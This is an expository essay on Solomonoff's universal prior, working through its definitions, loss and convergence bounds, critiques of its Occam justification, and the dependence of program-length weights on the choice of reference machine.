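# The universal prior: weighting computable worlds by simplicity, and acting on the weights

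## The problem of weighing every possible world

The universal prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Ray Solomonoff devised it around 1960 as a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. Later writers applied the same weights to whole universes, to work out which one an observer probably inhabits and how someone unsure of the answer should act.

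### Where starting probabilities come from

Under Bayes's rule, a reasoner who sees new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first to its probability under the second. Suppose a coin that is either fair or two-headed lands heads ten times in a row. This is certain if the coin is two-headed and has probability 1/1024 if it is fair, so the ten tosses multiply the odds in favour of two heads by 1024. Someone who began at even odds is now 99.9 per cent sure that the coin has two heads. Someone who began by thinking that one coin in a million is two-headed now puts the chance at about 0.1 per cent. Both have applied the rule correctly, and the rule does not determine which of them started with the right odds.

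The problem of priors, or how to choose the degrees of belief one starts from, has no general solution on the subjective Bayesian view, which originated with Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. As Sterkenburg (2026) describes that view in *Solomonoff Induction*, rationality requires a person's degrees of belief to fit together and to change by Bayes's rule, but it doesn't constrain where they start. A prior expresses assumptions about the world that will serve well in some circumstances and badly in others, so no prior is universal. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had hoped for a logical probability, fixed by reason alone, that a body of evidence confers on a prediction. Over the decades he dropped one constraint after another and moved towards the subjective view.

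A short string of symbols is enough to show the difficulty. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, considers 010011000. Perhaps the runs of 0s and 1s have lengths one, two, three and so on, in which case the next symbol is 1. Or perhaps the lengths double, one, two, four, and the next symbol is 0. Infinitely many other rules also fit, and the data cannot choose among them, because every one of them fits perfectly. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this the new riddle of induction.)

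Giving every hypothesis the same weight does not work either, because any equal positive weight, added up over infinitely many hypotheses, exceeds one. At most a hundred hypotheses can each have a probability of one per cent or more. The weights therefore have to shrink somewhere along the list, but the order is still open. Solomonoff proposed ordering the hypotheses by program length, with shorter programs getting more weight.

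### Strings, programs and machines

A binary string is a row of 0s and 1s, such as 01101. Binary strings can encode anything that people can write down exactly, from a novel to a table of measurements. They can also encode programs, which are finite lists of instructions.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised clerk who works with a pen and an endless paper tape, following a fixed table of instructions without using judgement. Each table defines one Turing machine. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which takes any other machine's table and input and does what that machine would have done. A laptop approximates a universal machine, since the same hardware can play chess or add up figures depending on the program. Some programs run for ever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which ones.

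An infinite sequence is computable if some program can give the correct symbol at any position in it. The sequence 010101… is computable, and so are the binary digits of π, which look random. Most infinite sequences are not computable, because all the programs can be put in one numbered list and the sequences are too numerous for any such list. Similarly, few finite strings have short descriptions. There are 1,048,576 strings of twenty bits and only 1,023 strings of fewer than ten bits that could serve as programs for them, so fewer than one in a thousand twenty-bit strings has a description less than half its length.

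The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) illustrates the idea with a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces that string with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>, about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, the same as for any other string of a hundred bits. Yet nobody who saw the hundred 1s would believe that a fair coin had produced them. A very short program can print this string, whereas a typical string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

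A machine must be able to detect where its program ends. It can do so if the programs form a prefix-free code, a set in which no program is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free, so a machine that has read 110 has a complete program and can start running it. If a program of n bits has weight 2^-n, the weights in this set are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to one. If 01 is added to the set, a machine that has read 0 can no longer determine whether to stop, and the weights sum to 5/4.

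With such a code, we can picture the universal prior by imagining that a fair coin toss supplies each bit the machine reads. The tosses spell out a given ten-bit program with probability (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1024, and a given eleven-bit program with probability 1/2048. The prior probability of an output is the chance that the tosses spell out some program that prints it. If one ten-bit program and two twelve-bit programs print the same string, and no others do, the string's probability is 1/1024 + 2/4096, or 3/2048. If a thirty-bit program prints the hundred 1s, then random programs produce that string with a probability of at least 2<sup>−30</sup>, about one in a billion. That is about 10<sup>21</sup> times the probability of producing the hundred symbols directly by coin tosses.

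The prior gives a qualified answer to the riddle of 010011000. If the rule with growing runs takes 40 bits to program and the doubling rule takes 43, the first gets eight times the weight of the second. Considering only those two rules, the next digit is therefore eight times as likely to be 1 as 0. On a different reference machine, the doubling rule might have the shorter program.

Hutter and colleagues appeal to two maxims to justify these weights. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that is consistent with the facts, which is why no program gets zero weight, and Occam's razor is to prefer the simple ones. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, add Laplace's principle of indifference, since all descriptions of the same length get the same weight. These principles make the rule attractive, but they don't explain why a shorter program should be more likely to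 be true. Sterkenburg concludes in his thesis that the theory does not justify Occam's razor.

Weighing "every" possible world also involves an assumption, because the prior covers only the hypotheses that a program can express. These include every hypothesis that anyone could specify well enough to calculate with, but they are a tiny fraction of the logical possibilities. The philosopher Colin Howson objected that a restriction on language does not justify ignoring the rest. Some people reply that nature is computable. That may be true, but it is a claim about physics and does not follow from Turing's analysis of what a human clerk can calculate. A subjective Bayesian can therefore say that the universal prior is one more prior with an assumption built in. The assumption is unusually weak, however, which is much of the prior's appeal.

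### Worlds, laws and observations

So far the weights have applied to strings. A string can represent a whole world history, a law that allows for chance, or the stream of observations that one observer receives. Writers on the subject switch between these meanings, and much confusion comes from conflating them.

The differences can be counted in a toy world that consists only of a thousand tosses of a fair coin. A world program generates the whole history of one possible world, so here it has to print all thousand outcomes. The outcomes follow no pattern, so the program must contain them in full, which takes 1,000 bits. If the instructions take another 20 bits, the program's weight is 2<sup>−1020</sup>.

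Another reasoner might prefer to weigh laws instead of histories. The law "each toss is fair" is a program that calculates probabilities instead of printing a history. It is 20 bits long, so its weight is 2<sup>−20</sup>, and it assigns the actual history a probability of 2<sup>−1000</sup>. The product is again 2<sup>−1020</sup>. More generally, Sterkenburg treats the weighted average over laws and the machine with random input as two equivalent formulations of one theory. The choice between them hardly affects how a reasoner predicts the next toss, but it matters more for whether he thinks he is uncertain about the outcomes of one chancy law or about which of a vast number of fixed histories he inhabits.

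An inhabitant of the toy world sees only tosses 501 to 510. A program for that observation stream alone needs the 20 bits of instructions and ten bits for the outcomes, so its weight is 2<sup>−30</sup>. A reasoner who starts from worlds gets a different figure. Each world program contains the ten outcomes among a thousand, and extracting them requires a pointer of about ten more bits to specify where they begin. The ten tosses are consistent with 2<sup>990</sup> histories, each now with weight 2<sup>−1030</sup>, for a total of 2<sup>−40</sup>. Adding up the histories cancels the bits for the unseen tosses, so the difference between the two figures comes entirely from the pointer.

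Solomonoff's theory predicts a stream of data without needing to specify where in the world the stream comes from. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber instead considers whole worlds. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), he asks how probable it is that you live in a particular universe, given that several contain you, and concludes that the probability is proportional to that universe's prior. If three universes contain you and their programs are 10, 11 and 13 bits long, their weights are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1, so the probability that you live in the simplest is 8/13, or about 62 per cent.

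That calculation gives a universe full credit for containing you, however small a part of it you occupy. As Schmidhuber himself pointed out in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), a very short program can run all computable universes by giving each a share of its steps in turn, while most individual universes have no short program. If that program gets full credit for everything it contains, it will outweigh almost any rival explanation of any observation, but it will predict nothing, because it also contains every continuation of that observation. Any weighting of worlds therefore needs a penalty for specifying the observer's location within them.

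### From symbol sequences to universes

Solomonoff studied physics at Chicago, where he attended Carnap's courses, and spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi recount an exchange there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers, who thought that every mathematical problem could be reduced to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered the problem of predicting the rest of a sequence from its beginning as a counterexample. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that had produced the beginning would supply a reasonable continuation if it kept running, but the participants took the discussion no further.

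Solomonoff took up the idea in a report of November 1960, which assigned a sequence the probability 2<sup>−n</sup> if its shortest binary description had n digits. He gave the full account in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which offered four models of prediction, though he admitted that "few rigorous results are presented". The paper attracted little notice until 1968, when Andrei Kolmogorov began to refer to it. Kolmogorov had reached the same measure of complexity independently, while trying to define what makes a single finite string random, and Gregory Chaitin also invented it. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin found Solomonoff's informal style hard to follow and built his own framework, published in 1970 and 1971, which made the prior mathematically rigorous. Solomonoff welcomed Levin's version, but its probabilities can add up to less than one, and he argued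 for years that they should be rescaled.

For decades this remained a theory about sequences of data. Schmidhuber was apparently the first to apply it to entire universes, in a 1997 paper. He imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs every computable universe on one big computer, and asked how likely it is that a short algorithm runs ours. He concluded that one probably does, because our universe's history so far could have been much noisier.

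At about the same time, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every self-consistent mathematical structure exists, and suggested giving them all equal statistical weight. Schmidhuber correctly replied in 2000 that infinitely many structures cannot all have the same nonzero probability, and he concluded that Tegmark's multiverse also needs weights based on complexity.

On 15 January 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai answered a message from the cryptographer Hal Finney about Schmidhuber's article. In his reply, *Re: algorithmic complexity of God* (1998), Dai called the article's ideas similar and complementary to Tegmark's, and noted that neither Schmidhuber nor Tegmark cited the other. That evening, in *ANNOUNCE* (1998), he invited people to join "everything", a new mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist. One topic he suggested was what a reasonable prior would be for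 the universe one is in. *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, an early contribution, treated a world as an infinite string of which only the first n bits matter, gave it a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>, and presented the result as the measure that Dai was looking for.

The list soon went beyond prediction. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from one's existence as a certain kind of observer, and it needs a reference class, the set of observers among whom one might have found oneself. In the 2001 thread *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai called the choice of that class a serious problem and suggested that a theory of everything might be useful without it. His example was an oracle without feelings, built to accomplish some goal, which hardly anybody would include in their reference class but which still has to make decisions. One rule quoted in the thread was to compare what would happen if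 all instances of you made the same choice. The next year Finney asked whether it is better to run one very pleasant experience twice, identically, or to run it once along with a different and slightly less pleasant one, and Dai (2002) responded in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*. Running the same experience twice gives a higher average but less variety. A prior over worlds can't settle the question, because the answer depends on what copies of an experience are worth.

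### Predicting, locating and choosing

Solomonoff used the universal prior only for prediction. Schmidhuber and contributors to the everything list also wanted to use it to work out where an observer is, and Dai wanted to use it to guide choices. The later uses depend on the earlier ones, so a reasoner has to take them roughly in that order. He must first write the prior down and draw predictions from it, which means choosing a language for the programs, deciding what to do when the weights sum to less than one, and working within the limits of a finite computer. Only then can he look for himself inside a world, and decide how to count copies of himself and how to treat infinite worlds. Before he acts on the weights, he also has to deal with worlds he will never observe and with hypotheses that may contain agents with an interest in what he predicts. When he does act, he will face outcomes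 with very small probabilities and very large stakes.

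## Defining the prior and predicting with it

One definition of the universal prior gives the probability of a string as a finished object, such as a number or a complete file. Another gives the probability that a stream of symbols, which may never end, begins with that string. The prior can also be defined as an average over laws, which matches the definition for streams.

### Three definitions

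For finished objects, the definition is the familiar coin-toss picture written as a formula. On a prefix-free universal machine, the probability of a string x is

P(x) = the sum of 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup> over all programs p that print x and halt,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The shortest such program has length K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and contributes 2<sup>−K(x)</sup> on its own. The longer programs add surprisingly little. By Levin's coding theorem of 1974, which Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, write as P(x) = 2<sup>−K(x)+O(1)</sup>, they raise the total by at most a constant factor, the same for every string. If K(x) is 30 and the constant is 2<sup>5</sup>, then P(x) lies between 2<sup>−30</sup> and 2<sup>−25</sup>.

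Predicting a stream requires a monotone machine. It reads its program one bit at a time, writes its output one bit at a time and can never erase what it has written. It may start printing before it has read the whole program, and it may go on for ever. The universal prior of x is now the chance that a universal monotone machine, reading coin tosses, prints something that begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup> over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

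A program is minimal if no shorter prefix of it makes the machine print x. Without this restriction, the sum would count the same tosses twice. After seeing x, a reasoner assigns probability M(x0)/M(x) to the next bit being 0.

P and M differ on a row of n ones. A short program prints ones forever, so M stays above a fixed positive value however large n becomes. P counts only programs that print exactly n ones and then halt. Such a program has to contain n in some form, which takes about twenty bits for a patternless number near a million, so P tends to fall as n grows.

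The remaining definition starts from laws that allow for chance. A semimeasure ν assigns each string x a number ν(x), the probability that the stream begins with x, and requires only that ν(x0) + ν(x1) is no greater than ν(x). A shortfall means that the stream may stop after x. The semimeasure is lower-semicomputable if some program can approximate it from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value but need not reveal how far they still have to go. Levin admitted these objects because no program can list all the computable probability measures, whereas a program can list all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures as ν<sub>1</sub>, ν<sub>2</sub> and so on. The prior is their weighted average:

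ξ(x) = w<sub>1</sub>ν<sub>1</sub>(x) + w<sub>2</sub>ν<sub>2</sub>(x) + …,

where every weight is positive, the weights sum to at most one, and some program can approximate the weights from below.

Textbooks had long treated M and ξ as interchangeable because each is within a constant factor of the other. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the two constructions give exactly the same class of priors, except for the value at the empty string. Every program that produces output on a universal machine consists of a code for some machine followed by an input for that machine. The coin tosses produce a given code of c bits with probability 2<sup>−c</sup>, and the machine it encodes takes the remaining tosses as input and generates one of the semimeasures. M is therefore an average of these semimeasures with weights 2<sup>−c</sup>. Conversely, for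 any suitable set of weights, one can build a universal machine whose code lengths reproduce them.

### An example with three worlds

Suppose a machine reads coin tosses and recognises only three codes. Code 0 runs world A, which prints zeros forever. Code 10 runs world B, which alternates 0101…. Code 110 runs world C, a fair coin, by copying all further tosses to the output. No world uses code 111. The weights of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

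The first bit is 0 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16 and 1 with probability 1/16. The other 1/8 is lost because it belongs to the unused code, which produces no output.

Suppose the reasoner sees 01. This rules out world A. World B was certain to print 01, so it keeps its weight of 1/4. World C had one chance in four of printing it, so its weight falls to 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. The total is 9/32, so B has a share of 8/9 and C has 1/9. B predicts 0 next and C gives 0 an even chance, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18, or about 94 per cent.

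Adding up the probabilities of the programs gives the same total. The machine prints 01 if the tosses begin with 10, which has probability 1/4, or with 11001, which has probability 1/32. The table shows how the reasoner responds to several possible records.

| Bits seen | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 | 17/26 |
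| 01 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 010 | 0 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 1/34 |
| 0101 | 0 | 32/33 | 1/33 | 65/66 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each further alternating bit doubles the odds for B against C, and the odds reach 2,048 to 1 after ten bits. A single bit that breaks the alternation eliminates B.

### Dominance and the bound on losses

The property that makes the prior useful takes two lines to prove:

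1. ξ(x) is the sum of all the terms w<sub>j</sub>ν<sub>j</sub>(x), and none of them is negative.
2. Therefore ξ(x) ≥ w<sub>i</sub>ν<sub>i</sub>(x) for every string x and every rival ν<sub>i</sub>.

This property is called dominance. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter gives the guaranteed fraction for a rival ν as 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup>, so the fraction is larger when the rival's program is shorter.

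Dominance limits how badly the prior can predict. A common way to score a predictor is by log loss: if it gave probability q to the bit that then occurred, it loses −log<sub>2</sub> q bits. A prediction of 1/2 costs one bit and a prediction of 1/1024 costs ten. Adding up losses corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss on x is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole of x. The prior's excess over a rival of weight w is therefore

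log<sub>2</sub>(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) = −log<sub>2</sub> w bits.

As Sterkenburg emphasises, this holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. In the example, B loses nothing on 01 while the mixture loses log<sub>2</sub>(32/9), about 1.83 bits, within the limit of two. On 011 the fair coin loses three bits and the mixture loses six, so the excess has reached its limit of three.

The prior's total log loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor with weight 2<sup>−20</sup> by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. If that predictor is perfect, the prior can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, because each such prediction adds at least one bit to the prior's loss.

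A similar result holds for bets with bounded stakes. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, showed that if the true law has weight w, the square root of the total expected loss is at most √(2 ln(1/w)) higher for someone who bets with the mixture than for someone who knows the true law. Suppose each bet can lose at most one unit, the true law has weight 2<sup>−20</sup>, and someone who knew it would lose 10,000 units on average. Someone betting with the mixture would lose at most about 11,080 on average.

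Some writers define a universal prior as any dominant prior, which admits more priors than defining it as a mixture. Wood and colleagues adjusted a dominant prior so that the first bit was 0 or 1 with probability exactly one half each. The adjusted prior still dominates all the semimeasures, but it isn't a mixture of them all, because every such mixture loses some probability at each step. Wood and colleagues also noted that the proofs of convergence rely only on dominance.

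### What convergence guarantees about the next prediction

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable probability law generates the data, then, with probability one, the prior's prediction of the next symbol approaches the true law's prediction. If the data are a fixed computable sequence, such as the digits of π, the probability the prior assigns to the correct next digit approaches 1. The result doesn't require anyone to know the law in advance or to include it in a short list of candidates.

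Not every reasonable-looking prior can confirm a universal hypothesis. Suppose that a reasoner regards all proportions of black ravens as equally likely and sees 1,000 ravens, all black. By Laplace's rule, the probability that the next million are all black is 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The probability that every raven in an infinite population is black starts at zero and stays there. If the reasoner instead gives half his initial weight to "all ravens are black", the probability of that hypothesis rises to 1,001/1,002 after the same 1,000 ravens. Hutter uses this comparison to argue for giving every computable hypothesis some weight.

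Convergence doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction will be good. The bound limits the total error over an endless sequence, and Hutter concedes that after a given number of observations it implies nothing about the next one. The reasoner also can't work out how much error remains, because the total depends on the complexity of the true law, which he doesn't know. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes convergence on a deterministic sequence as rapid because the probability the prior gives to the correct symbol at position t is within 1/t of 1 for all but a vanishing fraction of positions. There can still be infinitely many exceptions.

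Hutter showed that after n ones in a row, the probability of a 0 is 2<sup>−K(n)</sup> up to a constant factor, so the prior is least confident of another 1 when n is a simple number. If 2<sup>20</sup> takes 12 bits to specify and a patternless number of similar size takes 24, then someone who has seen the sun rise 2<sup>20</sup> times should think it about 4,000 times as likely to fail the next day as someone who has seen it rise the patternless number of times. Hutter calls this odd but "not completely absurd", since some things happen at round numbers, such as the software faults that people anticipated for 1 January 2000. The spikes in the probability of a 0 have a finite sum, and they blur together if the reasoner doesn't know exactly when the sequence began.

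The total bound can also greatly overstate how many errors remain. Hutter considers a stream that repeats one image whose complexity is a million bits. The total bound allows about a million errors. But once the first image is in the record, the rest of the law is short ("repeat it"), and a separate bound on future errors allows only a few more.

Convergence with probability one still allows predictions to fail on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) constructs, for some universal priors, a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness but on which the predictions do not converge to the true law. The paper leaves open whether other universal priors avoid this failure.

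The second limit is that the prior can overestimate the probability of an event that does not happen by an ever-growing factor. Suppose that after n − 1 zeros the chance of a 1 at step n is 1/(2n<sup>3</sup>). There is a 45 per cent chance that no 1 ever appears. Along such a run of zeros, the prior gives a 1 a probability of at least about 1/n<sup>2</sup>, up to a constant factor. If the probability is exactly 1/n<sup>2</sup>, then at step 1,000 it is one in a million, while the true probability is one in two billion. The difference is negligible, but the ratio is 2,000 and keeps growing, which would matter to someone with a great deal at stake on the rare event.

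### Do the results justify favouring short programs?

Hutter derives the preference for short programs from indifference between long ones. Suppose that some program of at most 30 bits generates the world. We pad every shorter program with idle bits until it is 30 bits long, and give all the padded programs equal weight. A ten-bit program has 2<sup>20</sup> padded versions and a twenty-bit program has 2<sup>10</sup>, so the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight. The derivation depends on a reason to be indifferent between programs rather than between histories, because indifference between histories would make every continuation equally likely and learning impossible.

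Leon Lang derives the universal prior in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. He assumes only that some program computes our world. Since we do not know which, he models the program as a string of random bits read by a universal monotone machine. Every program that prints anything begins with a code for a law, so drawing a program at random amounts to drawing a law and then generating a history from it. The prior weight of a law is the chance that random bits begin with any of its codes, so a law with a short code gets a large weight. The derivation does not use Kolmogorov complexity.

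Lang's weights differ from the usual 2<sup>−K</sup> because a law can also gain weight by having many codes. If 1,024 codes of thirty bits all express the same law, that law gets as much weight as one with a single twenty-bit code. This might apply to a physical theory that works equally well in many coordinate systems. Lang's weights have two defects that the 2<sup>−K</sup> weights don't. Probably no program can approximate Lang's weights from below, and a change of machine can alter them by an unlimited factor.

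Both sets of weights give sequences the same probabilities, up to a constant factor. Lang shows that different priors over laws can make identical predictions. For example, if a third law is an even mixture of two others, assigning probability one third to each of the three gives the same predictions as assigning one half to each of the other two. Good predictions therefore cannot establish a law's prior probability.

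Lang regards the random program as a useful model and doesn't expect the universe to have come from one. He also points out that the error bound would hold even if an adversary had chosen the program to make prediction hard, so the bound doesn't depend on the assumption of randomness that motivated the weights.

The other main argument rests on dominance. Hutter shows that no other simple, computable way of weighting laws gives an essentially better bound than 2<sup>−K</sup>. If someone's preferred weighting takes 50 bits to describe, switching to 2<sup>−K</sup> raises the bound on excess log loss by no more than about 50 bits, whichever law is true. The weights also penalise theories built to fit known data. Listing 1,000 patternless bits of data multiplies a theory's weight by about 2<sup>−1000</sup>, which cancels what the theory gains by fitting them.

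In March 2026 Sterkenburg replied that these results depend entirely on dominance and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. The prior is reliable because it dominates every rival, and it does so however it is written down. It can be read as a preference for short programs only if the machine's input comes from tossing a fair coin. But Sterkenburg had proved in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) that other random inputs, including tosses of a biased coin, give the same class of priors. If the coin lands 1 nine times in ten, a program of ten 1s has weight 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, while the one-bit program 0 has weight 0.1. Length no longer determines weight, but suitable machines still yield exactly the same priors over sequences.

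The three worlds illustrate his point. Swapping the weights of A and C gives the fair coin, which has the longest code, a weight of 1/2 and the row of zeros a weight of 1/8. After 01, the probability that the next bit is 0 is then 5/6 instead of 17/18. After ten alternating bits, the odds for B against C are 512 to 1 instead of 2,048 to 1. The reasoner needs two more bits to reach the same odds, but it still becomes nearly certain of B if the bits keep alternating.

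Sterkenburg adds that every probability assignment corresponds to some scheme of description lengths, with a probability of 1/8 matching a three-bit description. Any predictor therefore favours what is simple in some language, and the advice to prefer simplicity has little content until someone justifies the language. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) he had already concluded that the theory's real assumption is "effectiveness", roughly that the data come from something computable.

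He is right that convergence cannot show that simple laws are more likely. Hutter's comparison of weightings withstands the criticism, but it only gives a reason to hedge with 2<sup>−K</sup> weights, which do nearly as well as any alternative that is easy to describe. How far they fall short depends on a constant that varies with the language, and when data are scarce this constant can matter more than the data.

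Whether simple patterns are more common is partly an empirical question. Alaskandarani and Dingle examined four processes that turn random inputs into patterns: a simple computing device, economic time series from the World Bank, computer-predicted folds of RNA molecules, and random polynomial curves. They guessed which of two patterns was more probable by choosing the one that compressed better. For pairs generated by the processes, the guess was right 78 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they drew pairs from the list of distinct patterns, with each pattern equally likely to be drawn, accuracy ranged from 63 to 80 per cent.

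Simplicity was thus a useful guide, but many simple patterns were very rare. In the time series, where 1 marks a value above the average, a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about a thousand times as common as a string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although both had the same measured complexity. A steady rise produces the first pattern, while the second needs one sudden dip. The coding theorem rules out such differences in frequency only for universal machines running random programs, and most natural processes are more limited than universal machines.

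Mingard and colleagues are more sympathetic to the theory in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). They found that neural networks with random settings tend to compute simple functions, and they regard the link between algorithmic information theory and Occam's razor as unsettled. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting, but he sees it as one particular bias that suits some kinds of data and still needs its own explanation.

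### The objection from quantum coin flips

The post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* argues that physics contradicts the prior. An observer flips a quantum coin a million times and finds no pattern. The Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurements, makes every sequence of the next thousand flips equally likely. Under the universal prior, a thousand heads in a row is more likely than any given patternless sequence. The post says this bias should be measurable and that real quantum flips pass every known test of randomness with no sign of it, but it cites no specific experiment.

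The bias exists, and we can estimate its size. Suppose the law "every flip is fair" takes 20 bits, as in the earlier example, and "fair for a million flips, then always heads" takes 40. Both laws give the first million flips the same probability, so the odds stay at 2<sup>20</sup> to 1 in favor of the fair law. If these were the only two laws, the observer would put the chance that the next thousand flips all land heads at about one in a million. Under the Born rule, the chance is 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>301</sup>.

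The post goes further and claims that the hundred simplest programs that fit the record outweigh everything else. Such a program outweighs any single patternless continuation, but there are nearly 2<sup>1000</sup> of those continuations, and together they carry almost all the weight of the fair-coin law. A hundred laws like the one that switches to heads would together have about a ten-thousandth of that weight.

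An experiment could not measure the bias either. The bias raises the probability of heads on the next flip by about half a millionth. Detecting that would take about a trillion flips, but the first tails eliminates the law responsible. Laws that switch at other times take its place, but the description of each must include its switching time, and their combined weight is finite.

The main answer, given in the post itself, is that the Born rule is computable and therefore already in the mixture. With a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, the fair-coin law can never give a record more than 2<sup>20</sup> times the probability that the prior gives it (a difference of 20 bits), however many flips the observer records. By Hutter and Muchnik's bound, the prior is expected to give either side a probability of 60 per cent or more on at most about 1,370 flips, however long the sequence. A fair coin is also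 unlikely to produce a record that is much more probable under the prior than under the fair-coin law. The prior's probabilities for all strings of a given length sum to at most one, so no more than one string in a thousand can have a thousand times the probability that a fair coin gives it.

The prior differs from the Born rule in one way that data could reveal, because it leaves open the possibility that the flips come from a short program whose output only looks random. If a 60-bit program were producing them, it would be as probable as the fair-coin law after 40 flips and a million times as probable after 60. Nobody can test every such program, but a single wrong prediction permanently rules a program out.

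## Choosing the language in which worlds are described

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so a reasoner who weighs worlds by program length must first choose a reference machine. The invariance theorem guarantees that changing the machine alters the complexity of every object by at most a fixed number of bits. That number can be very large, though, and the theory of computation does not identify a best machine.

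### How far two languages can disagree

Let K<sub>U</sub>(x) and K<sub>V</sub>(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x on two universal machines, U and V. Because U is universal, some string t turns it into a copy of V: after reading t, U treats the rest of its input exactly as V would. Call t a translator. The theorem is that

K<sub>U</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>V</sub>(x) + ℓ(t) for every x.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a short proof that joins two programs. Let p be the shortest program for x on V. If U reads the translator t followed by p, it prints x, so U's shortest program for x is at most ℓ(t) + ℓ(p) long. A translator in the other direction limits K<sub>V</sub>(x) in the same way. Neither translator depends on x, so each adds the same length for a ten-bit string as for the history of a universe.

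Suppose both translators are 100 bits long. A world program of 300 bits on V then has a counterpart on U of between 200 and 400 bits, so the world's weight can rise or fall by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If a rival world's program keeps its length, the odds between the two worlds shift by the same factor. The largest possible shift in the odds is a factor of 2<sup>200</sup>, which occurs when one program grows by 100 bits and the other shrinks by 100.

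Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes python^10, a deliberately awkward version of the programming language Python. Outside quoted text, every letter or digit must appear ten times in a row, or the machine deletes it. Writing "print" takes fifty letters. But Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. A programmer can write "exec" with forty letters, add two brackets and two quotation marks, and put any ordinary Python program between the quotation marks. These 44 characters, or 352 bits at eight bits per character, serve as a translator from Python to python^10. With them, a program of 10,000 letters needs about 10,044 characters in python^10 instead of 100,000.

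Yet python^10 hardly changes the odds between hypotheses. Nearly every program is shortest when it is run through "exec". This adds the same 352 bits to each, which cancel when we compare two of them. Only programs with fewer than five letters or digits outside quotation marks are shorter when written directly.

Müller describes a machine that looks far less awkward but does much more harm. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. A second machine prints s if its input is 0, and otherwise drops the leading 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is universal, and every other program is only one bit longer on it, yet it gives s a probability of more than one half. The invariance theorem still holds, because the ordinary machine needs a translator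 of about a million bits to imitate the new one. The same construction can give any chosen string a one-bit program.

A bad choice of language can also prevent learning. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, scramble an agent's actions with random bits, and the same method can be adapted to prediction. The adapted machine reads a million bits, runs the rest of its input as an ordinary program, and flips the nth output symbol whenever the nth of those million bits is a 1. This machine is still universal, since a million 0s leave the output unchanged. But random scrambling bits make all outputs of a given length equally likely, so the prior gives 0 and 1 equal chances for each of the first million symbols, even if every earlier symbol was 0.

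### Agreement in the long run and agreement now

Universal priors based on two different machines may disagree about a particular world today. If the machines are fixed and the true law is computable, both priors converge to that law with probability one given unlimited data, and so converge to each other. People often cite this result to defend the universal prior, saying that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering.

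The laws "always 0" and "0 for a million steps, then always 1" both fit a record of a million zeros perfectly. On machine U the first law takes 20 bits and the second takes 40, and on machine V the lengths are swapped. A reasoner who considers only these laws and uses U gives odds of about a million to one that the next symbol is 0, while one who uses V gives the same odds that it is 1.

If a 0 appears, V's user drops the switching law and the two agree from then on. V might also have short programs for laws that switch after two or three million steps. But the steady law has a weight of 2<sup>−40</sup> on V, so by the loss bound V's user can make at most two mistakes with a loss of 20 bits each.

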